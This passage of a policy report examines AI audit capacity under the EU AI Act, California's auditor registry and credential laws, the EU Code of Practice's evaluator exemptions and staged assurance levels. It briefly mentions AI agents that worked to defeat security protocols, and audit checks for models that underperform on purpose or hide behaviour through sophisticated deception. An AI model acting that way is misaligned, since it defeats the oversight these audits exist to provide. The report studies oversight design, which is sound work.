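Medical devices may be the hardest case. In October 2025, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the AI Act (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). After negotiators agreed on the new dates, Team-NB said that even these might come too soon. Authorities could start designating notified bodies only after the EU and national governments had adopted further implementing rules, which Team-NB thought might happen in early 2027.

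That would leave at most 19 months for the authorities to designate the notified bodies and for those bodies to assess the devices. The bodies can do little assessment before they are designated. If designation took a year, they would have about seven months to assess every device that needed a certificate by August 2028. Team-NB also expects late standards to make each assessment more complicated. It predicts bottlenecks near the deadline and, under current policies, a "failed implementation" of the Act for medical devices.

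Team-NB's members sell these assessments and would benefit from a quicker, lighter designation process. They also know the process well and went through a shortage of certifiers under the EU's medical-device rules. The forecast depends on its start date, and a country that began designating bodies in 2026 would gain several months. The temporary power for existing notified bodies could also help, if authorities interpret it generously.

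Team-NB complained that almost two years had already gone largely unused because lawmakers had not put the designation procedures in place. This complicates the case for waiting, since an extra year is of little use if authorities let it pass in the same way.

### What the delay costs

The shortage of notified bodies cannot justify the whole postponement. Companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring software assess their own systems, so they would not have had to wait for an assessor in August 2026. The case for giving them more time depends on missing standards, guidance and national regulators. That case is weaker because companies can show compliance without a harmonised standard, although doing so costs more and leaves them less sure that a regulator will agree, especially if they are small and have no compliance staff.

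For some systems, the delay will last much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The amended Act applies this exemption to a whole type and model, so a company that sells one unit of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Frequent updates may bring many AI systems under the rules, and providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a company that would struggle to make its system comply has a good reason to launch it early and avoid significant design changes.

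Niestadt reports that non-profits and members of the public disputed the need for a new timetable when the Commission asked for views, and that the European consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay. Shortly before the proposal came out, civil society groups and trade unions called for an end to attempts to reopen the AI Act. Any applicants whom a hiring system treats unfairly in 2027 lose a protection that the EU had promised them, even though the system's provider never needed a notified body.

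The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the general aim of fixing problems with implementing the Act. But they objected, among other things, to the Commission's plans to stop requiring companies to register systems that the companies themselves had judged not to be high-risk, and to weaken the duty to train staff about AI. A shortage of assessors does not explain either change, since companies can register a system or train their staff without a notified body. Lawmakers kept the registration duty in a simpler form but softened the training duty.

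The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, because it regarded the amendments as technical and saw no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Parliament and the Council then chose a different option for the start date. An impact assessment could have compared the two options and weighed the savings against the harm people might suffer while the rules were on hold.

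Other critics think the delay did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. This objection is separate from the shortage of assessors, because if the requirements are excessive, companies will still face them in December 2027, however many notified bodies exist by then.

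But supporters of waiting are asking for time, and it can be worthwhile if public bodies use it to finish their own work. The amended Act gives the Commission deadlines in 2027 for several pieces of guidance. It also sets a deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation, but none for national authorities to decide on their applications.

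## The case for government building and certifying the suppliers

Requiring AI audits by law creates demand for auditors, and delaying the requirement gives them time to prepare, but neither gives them the skills to do the work. Supporters of government action therefore want the state to help create the profession. It could set competence standards for auditors, license those who meet them, pay for research into better tests, and use its own staff for the most sensitive work.

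Supporters of certification argue that a mandate alone would send much of the new money to superficial auditors. Suppose a careful audit costs $3 million and a superficial one $500,000. Both end in a signed report, and few outsiders can tell them apart, so a developer that only needs the signature saves $2.5 million by hiring the superficial firm. Postponing the mandate doesn't help, because the careful firm will still cost six times as much when the duty begins. A licence that the superficial firm cannot get would remove the cheaper option, provided that the licensing authority can tell the two firms apart.

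Official approval can also become a bottleneck, as the EU's trouble with notified bodies shows. That risk is smaller if the state starts approving auditors before it requires anyone to hire them, which is the order California has chosen.

### California's two tiers

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that a law-firm briefing on Mondaq describes as the first in the country to regulate who may conduct AI audits. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors with proven expertise, whom it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). Supporters treated the bills as a pair, and Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic group, called them complementary in a letter to the legislature.

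Registration applies to anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit", which means checking the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit from 1 January 2029 without registering. Auditors must tell the state which California laws they audit against, which certifications they hold and what procedures they follow. They may not review their own earlier work, and they must turn down a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The public can report misconduct to the state's Government Operations Agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

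These rules mostly concern honesty and record-keeping. An auditor has to list its certifications, but registration does not appear to involve any test of skill. A customer can learn from the registry who the auditor is and how it promises to work, but not whether it could find a dangerous capability that a developer had missed. Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules because the state's accountancy board already regulates them. The exemption makes it easier for firms that know how to audit to enter the market, but it doesn't give them any knowledge of frontier models.

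The IVO credential is meant to address competence. The Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs, and applicants must set out their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The final text of SB 813, as published by the legislation-tracking website GovBuddy, requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over false statements in its application or cybersecurity lapses.

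An organisation that tests models without checking legal compliance can probably apply as well. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits compliance, but it adds that an IVO need not do compliance audits to register. If the agency interprets this broadly, the credential will be open to the evaluators who know frontier models best.

The original SB 813 was more ambitious. According to the bill's history on CalMatters, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Those bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. A later version would have had a new state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems. Under that version, an audit could check a model against state law or an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis.

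The final law certifies auditors instead of models. The agency must consider existing standards, consult working groups, and publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. This makes the public less likely to mistake an auditor's credential for a promise that a model is safe. But the law also leaves each IVO to propose its own methods, so results may be hard to compare.

### What an audit is worth in court

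SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO or have an audit. Its main incentive for doing so applies in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where having been audited under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

If a bank's AI agent leaked customers' account details, the bank could cite its audit as evidence that it took care. The customers could answer that the auditor never looked at the agent's access to accounts, or that the bank ignored the auditor's findings, and the court could still rule for them. The presumption of reasonable care that legislators dropped would have put the burden of proof on the customers.

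The reward may be small. Courts commonly hear evidence about a defendant's precautions anyway, and the Mondaq briefing calls the exact meaning of the phrase unclear. The rule also depends on the standard the auditor used and does not mention the IVO credential, so a company might get the same benefit from a registered auditor without the credential. Auditors will therefore have little reason to seek it unless customers or insurers ask for it, or a later law requires it.

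### The dates and the money

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products and to AI agents that worked to defeat security protocols.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
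| Open the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |

The Mondaq briefing gives the new registry date as 1 May 2027 in one place and 1 December 2027 in another. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* lists the May date for the IVO criteria and the December date for the registry. That is probably right, and it would explain the discrepancy in the briefing.

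Illinois requires its first audits from 1 January 2028, a year before California bans unregistered auditors. A developer based in San Francisco could therefore use an unregistered auditor throughout 2028. Even after that, California's ban might not apply to the Illinois audit, since auditors register to check compliance with California's laws and the Illinois audit concerns Illinois law. If the registry and the credential are ready on time, a developer could still cite its auditor's California credential as evidence of the competence that Illinois demands.

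California's ability to meet its own deadlines depends partly on money. In August 2025 the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Registration fees will go into a fund for running the registry. If 50 auditors registered and fees had to cover the lower estimate, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a small evaluator would struggle to afford. With 500 auditors, the fee would fall to $10,000. Taxpayers will therefore probably have to fund much of the system until the profession has grown. SB 813 contains no appropriation, and legislators removed an earlier clause that would have let the state charge IVOs for the cost of designating them.

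### What Newsom's advisers recommended

The order also gave state officials until 16 November 2026 to recommend stronger laws. They met the deadline with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates to that day. Newsom presented the report two days later (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on the design of regulatory systems, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

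The recommendations would replace most of the voluntary scheme with a compulsory one. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, which developers of advanced models would have to meet during training and after release. Licensed IVOs would turn those standards into test procedures, assess the models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose.

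This division of labour deals with a weakness in SB 813. Officials would decide what a developer has to achieve, and IVOs would decide how to test for it, since they can change their methods faster than an agency can change a regulation. IVOs might still disagree about a model, but they would measure it against the same requirements.

The report also suggests funding CalCompute, a planned public cloud service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. Evaluators need a lot of computing power, so cheap public access could help new ones start. But the surcharge would make audits more expensive, giving companies another reason to skip them while they are voluntary, so it makes sense only if audits are mandatory.

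Another proposal would let officials order a developer to shut down a model immediately, before any court review, if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. Officials would have to judge that evidence within hours, so they would need either experts on the state's payroll or an auditor who already knew the model well. The state would therefore need some technical capacity of its own even if private firms did all the routine audits.

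None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's existing frontier AI law, also concludes that the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

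The November report covers only catastrophic risk. Its co-authors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would later make it easier to examine models for other harms, such as discrimination or damage to children's mental health. This is plausible for the legal rules, since the state could reuse those on licences and conflicts of interest. Expertise would transfer less easily, because someone who can test whether a model helps build a weapon may know nothing about child psychology.

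### When the state should do the audit itself

Licensing rests on the assumption that private firms should do the work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes in other industries to see when that assumption holds. It finds that the best split between public and private auditors depends on the danger the industry poses, the sensitivity of the information auditors see, and the cost of verifying a company's claims. All three are high for frontier AI.

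Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internal workings. An auditor who can inspect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) could also leak them, and one who learns how a model helps with a biological weapon would have information that no private firm should sell. For tests that need only an ordinary user's access, and for audits of governance and security, they think a private market under public oversight may be more efficient. Other industries already have plenty of experience with such audits.

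They suggest that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds of public employees for this work, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences, with the number depending on the industry's risk, size and concentration. At a hypothetical $500,000 each per year in pay and overheads, 200 employees would cost $100 million, ten times the upper estimate for California's registry.

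The US government already does some testing of its own. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in June 2026 to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can then give the government access. This fits Stein and colleagues' advice on sensitive information, except that developers may refuse access. The order also states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for AI models.

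Hatheway (2026) criticised an earlier plan for such reviews in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that a review without consequences is not real oversight. Hatheway notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body set up to evaluate models, also works through voluntary agreements. Even a well-staffed public tester can learn little if companies decide what it sees.

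### Three federal bills and a British alternative

Congress could give federal testers stronger powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how much of the work the government would do.

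The Frontier Act relies most on private suppliers, since it would license IVOs to assess models. Its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would license assessors without defining what a model has to pass. The Act has some support in both parties. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) names Republican Jay Obernolte as a supporter and reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September.

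Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A shortage of federal staff would then delay releases, much as a shortage of notified bodies can keep medical devices off the European market.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, giving the new regulator time to hire. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, which is very optimistic, they would start in July 2028, six months after the Illinois audit duty. Eighteen months would be short for recruiting hundreds of specialists, and the European experience suggests that the delay only helps if the government starts its own work on the first day.

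The UK's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025 sets out plans to build the profession but does not require anyone to be audited. The government planned to bring together a group to develop professional standards for people who assess AI, including a code of ethics and a description of the skills they need. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

The British plan avoids forcing companies to buy a service that barely exists. It starts with standards and methods, which an individual audit firm has little reason to fund because its competitors would benefit too. But the plan does little about weak demand. Newly qualified auditors still have to persuade customers to pay, and the firms that most need an audit may be the hardest to persuade. California has also set rules for auditors without guaranteeing them many customers so far, though the November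 recommendations would do so.

### Inspecting the auditors

A licence shows that a firm was competent when it applied, but it is much weaker evidence that the firm did a good job for a particular client three years later, especially if the audit file is confidential. California's agency can act on complaints, but the auditor and its client are best placed to complain, and both may be happy with a lenient report.

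The proposed oversight board for AI auditors would look for bad work without waiting for a complaint. It is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, sets auditing standards, inspects finished audits and can fine or bar firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Fees on public companies and brokers cover most of its costs, so it has little financial reason to please the auditors.

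An AI board could pick a finished audit of a developer's protections against theft, read the auditor's working papers and repeat some of the tests. The board would learn whether the auditor had tried to break in or had only read the security policy. Because there are few frontier developers, it could do this for every audit every year, which would be impossible in accounting. A board could also disqualify careless auditors, which no state body in Illinois can do. But its inspectors would need to understand frontier models at least as well as the auditors do, so the board would compete for the same scarce people.

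### Capture, slow standards and public pay

Even licensed auditors have good reason to please their clients. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit evaluator, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard evaluators say they need to be careful if they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

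Siegel-Singh would have companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Strict evaluators would still lose work if each developer picked its own evaluator, so the state would also have to assign the auditors, as the November report suggests. Auditors' income would then depend on satisfying the state.

Companies may also try to influence the state. SB 813 requires the working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside AI safety experts. The engineers have knowledge that officials need, and competition between their employers may stop any one company from writing rules that suit only itself. But the companies could still agree on rules that are easy for all of them. Publishing the working groups' drafts and the members' objections would help outsiders notice this, and SB 813 already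 requires a report to the legislature on what the groups find.

Official standards can also take a long time to write and soon go out of date. Europe's were still mostly unfinished a year and a half after their deadline. A licence makes this worse if it protects firms that use approved methods from competitors with better ones. SB 813 limits this danger by letting applicants propose their own methods and requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly. Some requirements also stay useful much longer than a list of test questions, which may be useless within months. For example, a rule that an auditor may not own shares in its client will make as much sense in 2030 as it does now. The state could therefore write the rules on independence, access and record-keeping first and leave the tests to the IVOs.

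Standards can also lower the quality of audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. But Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Both could be right, since the minimum depends on what officials put in the standard and whether anybody checks the work.

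Public pay may be the hardest problem, because a state that cannot hire experts cannot judge whether an applicant for certification has the necessary expertise. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector because universities cannot match the pay. Most governments also pay less than AI companies. Companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, so even a well-staffed agency might have to borrow computing power for its tests.

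Supporters can reply that the industry could pay for its own oversight. A 0.1% levy on $100 billion of developers' revenue would raise $100 million a year, enough for 200 employees at the hypothetical cost of $500,000 each. The legislature would also have to let the agency pay far more than the usual public salary scales, which other public employees may resent. Licensing alone takes fewer people than testing, so a state could start with a small, well-paid team to approve and inspect private auditors, then add its own testers later. California's agency has until 1 May 2027 to decide what counts as sufficient technical expertise in an IVO, and it will need at least a few people who have that expertise.

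## The case for mandates with exceptions and stages

A law can take effect before there are enough auditors if it also sets out what a developer must do when it cannot hire one. Suppose three developers each need an outside auditor at the same time, and only two auditors are available. Under a strict mandate, the third developer must hold back its model or break the law. If lawmakers wait until there are more auditors, none of the three models has to be audited. With an exception, two models are audited, and the third developer must show that it looked for an auditor and take extra precautions.

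An exception can also help to end the shortage. The regulator learns from a failed search which kind of expert is missing, and specialists learn from a public call that somebody will pay for their work. Lawmakers can then narrow the exception and ask for more thorough audits as the supply of experts grows. But companies that dislike outside scrutiny may try to keep the exception open.

### The EU's rule for general-purpose models

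The EU already has a rule of this kind. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, completed in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

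Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test a model for these risks, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security. The company must give them adequate access, computing power and time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

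A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The reference model must have been through the company's full risk assessment or have reached the market before the Code came out, but neither condition guarantees that an outsider tested it. The exemption probably matters most for smaller and cheaper models, since a new flagship usually scores higher than its predecessor.

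The other exemption covers a company that fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must have begun its search early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as one example of a suitable search. A company that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to add safeguards, restrict the release or keep the model off the market. The Code does not specify how much the uncertainty should count, so a company could acknowledge it and release the model anyway.

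The company must justify its use of either exemption in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is normally due by the day of release. But if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, and the interim version need not explain the failed search. Read literally, the Code also requires this explanation only if no outside evaluator took part. A developer that hired a cybersecurity specialist but nobody to test for manipulation might not have to explain the gap.

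A company whose search fails must still give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to a reference model. It normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who was too busy in March could therefore test the model in June, although people would have been using it for months.

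Small and medium-sized firms have the same duty to find an evaluator. They can ask the AI Office for help, which it "may" provide, and they can write less detailed reports.

### How the search clause took shape

The Decoder reported that the first draft of the Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as one possible tester. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), the third draft, issued on 11 March 2025, narrowed this duty and included a grace period until November.

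Nine days later, Soder and Oueslati described growing industry opposition to mandatory outside assessment and disputed that it would stifle innovation. They argued that European start-ups building on these models need independent evidence of the models' robustness but are too small to demand it from the developers. They added that assessment costs little compared with the millions or billions that large developers spend on training.

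Soder and Oueslati proposed exempting only companies that could find no qualified assessor within four weeks. The Code's period is the same length, at 20 business days, but its wording is looser. A company that found three qualified evaluators but could not agree terms with any of them would not be exempt under the proposal, though it could argue under the Code that it had failed to appoint one.

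It is unclear whether any company has used this exemption. Companies send their justification to the AI Office, and the summaries they publish need only describe their risk assessments at a high level. For the first year, the AI Office had no power to penalise a poor search. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines.

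The largest developers would now struggle to claim that they couldn't find anyone to hire. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. An auditor of safety practices may not be qualified to test a model for bioweapons risks, so the two duties don't fully overlap. But if six rich companies hire at the same time, a smaller developer is more likely to search in good faith and find nobody.

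### Assurance levels as stages

Even if a company finds an auditor, it cannot buy an audit that nobody yet knows how to do. A law could deal with this by using the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to require a basic audit now and a more thorough one later. Brundage and colleagues describe what an auditor can conclude at each level and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
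|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests from outside the model, some internal documents | Standard tests revealed no dangerous capability | Capabilities that are hard to draw out; practices that differ from the paperwork | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the model's workings, logs and staff | The company tested the model as it claimed and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
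| AAL-3 | Several years; full access | The company has no major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; full access, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. An AAL-1 auditor might test the model for three weeks and report finding no such ability. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the developer's own tests, look for signs that the model had underperformed on purpose, and check that the developer had released the same model it submitted for audit. An AAL-3 auditor would monitor the developer's use of computing power in case it was secretly training a more dangerous model. An AAL-4 auditor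 would assume that the developer might falsify its computing records and would check the hardware too.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because assessors had already run pilots at that level by January 2026. They consider it better evidence than a company's own assessment, although it would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields. The conclusions of an AAL-1 assessment also go out of date quickly and may not apply to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings.

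The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might include any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Brundage and colleagues argue that a more expensive audit is worthwhile where a mistake would do more harm or the company has a strong incentive to cut corners. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

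Some of this work has begun. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop concerns "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Such access could support an AAL-2 audit. But the AI Office is still asking how long these evaluators should stay, what they should see and when a developer may redact their reports.

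AAL-3 would require tamper-resistant records of a company's computing use, automatic detection of changes to its models, and auditors not paid by the company. AAL-4 would also need hardware that can prove what it has been running, several independent audit teams and probably government involvement. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

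A law that required AAL-3 from a fixed date would therefore risk repeating the EU's experience with standards that arrived late. Lawmakers could instead make the requirement depend on successful trials. But no one can test full access without a developer's cooperation, so developers could postpone the requirement by refusing to take part. A law with this trigger would also have to make the leading companies join the trials.

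### Four ways to spread out the demand

The earlier example of 400 systems that need certificates within two years shows what other staging tools can do. Auditors could complete only 250 full audits before the deadline, and their capacity then rose to 225 a year.

| Tool | Position at the deadline | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 250 systems certified; 150 from small companies exempt | A small company can have a dangerous system |
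| Phase-in by risk | The 250 riskiest certified; 150 have eight more months | Officials must rank the systems before anyone audits them |
| Equivalent audits | 250 newly certified; 150 rely on audits done under other rules | Companies pick the most lenient rules that count |
| Provisional certificates | 200 fully certified; 200 provisionally | Customers treat both certificates alike |

The provisional row is based on the assumption that a quick check takes a quarter of the work of a full audit. The 200 full audits and 200 quick checks then take exactly the available time. If auditors can build on the quick checks, they will finish the other 200 audits eight months after the deadline, when the original queue would also have cleared. The total work stays the same, but every system is at least partly examined by the deadline.

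A size threshold is the easiest to administer, because officials can look up revenue or computing power without judging how dangerous a model is. But the right number can change quickly. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. By July 2025, about a year after the Act became law, experts who had helped draft the Code were urging the Commission to raise the figure, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Illinois chose a threshold ten times the Act's.

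Phasing in a duty by risk sends scarce auditors where they can prevent the most harm. It works better with deadlines for broad groups of systems, such as those in the EU's postponed high-risk rules, than with deadlines for individual systems. If the law based each company's deadline on its own risk rating, companies would have a reason to understate their risks.

Accepting equivalent audits saves the most work when several governments want to know the same thing. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that the EU should specify evaluations and documents clearly enough for regulators elsewhere to interpret them, so that a developer can prepare one set of evidence for many countries. Christoph concedes that governments hoping to develop their own AI industries may prefer domestic rules, even if they cost more, because these build up local evaluators. Accepting equivalent audits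 can therefore ease a country's shortage of auditors while leaving it dependent on auditors abroad.

Provisional certificates suit AI better than many older products because even a full audit of an AI system soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to state the model version and safeguards it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade when these change materially. A provisional certificate could follow the same rules and also expire on a fixed date. If the regulator keeps renewing it without a full audit, the quick check used to issue it replaces the full audit in practice.

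### Searches that are meant to fail

The most serious weakness of an exception for failed searches is that a company can make its search fail on purpose. It could publish its call in August on a page few people read, offer a low fee, insist on approving the final report or require experience that almost nobody has. Any of these choices might look reasonable. A search costs very little, while an AAL-1 audit may cost $600,000, delay a release and turn up something embarrassing. Evaluators are unlikely to complain because they depend on developers for future work.

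The AI Office could make a sham search harder by publishing every call on its own website, along with the fee, access and publication rights on offer. It could also check the company's claim by asking the Network of Evaluators whether anyone had applied and why the company had turned them down. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for an earlier workshop mentions this network, whose members joined through events in December 2024 and April 2025.

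A company can still reject applicants by calling them unqualified, and the AI Office is trying to define that term. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes broad support for the proposal as well as some concerns. If officials set the pass mark too low, weak evaluators will qualify, but if they set it too high, so few will pass that companies can honestly claim they found none.

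Good enforcement cannot produce an evaluation when no outside evaluator is available, so the law also needs a substitute. The AI Office could test the model itself, as the first draft of the Code envisaged, although it would need the staff. Or the company could release the model only to a small group of vetted customers until an outsider had tested it. The limited release would reduce the company's sales, giving it a reason to search properly for an evaluator.

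### Closing the exception

The Code sets no end date for the failed-search exemption and no limit on how often a company may use it. A failed search can also exempt later models, because if a company finds no evaluator for one model but completes the rest of its risk assessment, that model can serve as the reference for others that are similarly safe. Lawmakers could prevent this by accepting a reference model only if an outside evaluator had assessed it.

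They could also give each exemption an expiry date. Signatories must generally update their reports on their most capable models every six months, and each update would be a natural time to repeat the search. At present a company need not update the report if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, so a model released without an outside evaluation could go without one for as long as it stays the same.

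The AI Office has restricted at least one kind of exception. Some companies' safety frameworks have "marginal risk" clauses, which can let a developer relax its safeguards if other developers have already released similarly dangerous models. In August 2026 the AI Office limited these clauses to exceptional circumstances and required strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. The office could treat failed searches the same way.

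Deadlines help only if they cover the work that matters. As Stan notes, the White House commitments set a deadline for companies to hire auditors but not for the auditors to finish, and the Illinois Act has the same gap.

A regulator could also publish the number of failed searches for evaluators each year, by type of risk. If failures became rarer as the number of evaluators grew, the regulator could shorten the list of acceptable excuses and eventually abolish the exemption. If companies kept reporting failed searches for cyber evaluators while qualified ones were available, it would have good reason to inspect those searches.

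## How many qualified AI auditors there are

The number of qualified AI auditors depends on what an auditor has to be able to do. Hundreds of companies in Britain alone sell some form of AI assurance, but only a handful of organisations have examined a frontier developer from the inside. Both sides of a dispute in Illinois could therefore find evidence for their view. When legislators there considered compulsory audits, the trade association NetChoice told them that qualified AI auditors did not exist, while the bill's House sponsor said that they did.

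### What the published figures count

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the largest figures, putting the British AI assurance market at 524 companies and about 12,500 employees. That market includes software tools as well as services, and third-party firms are a relatively small part of it. The smallest figure comes from Brundage and colleagues, who estimated in January 2026 that the main organisations testing frontier AI for safety had only a few hundred full-time staff doing that work.

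| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 524 companies | Companies in the UK market for AI assurance | How many do independent audits |
| 161 firms | Assurance firms based in the UK | How many have worked on frontier models |
| 12,500 people | Estimated employment in the UK's AI assurance sector | How many are auditors |
| £1.01 billion | Gross value added in 2024, which is roughly sales minus bought-in goods and services | How much customers spent on audits |
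| A few hundred people | Staff at non-profits and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI | How many could carry out a compliance audit |

The evaluators in the last row know frontier models best. In January, METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, but a developer probably couldn't hire a British government body for its Illinois audit.

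Accounting firms have many more people, but they would have to recruit frontier specialists from the evaluators or from the developers themselves.

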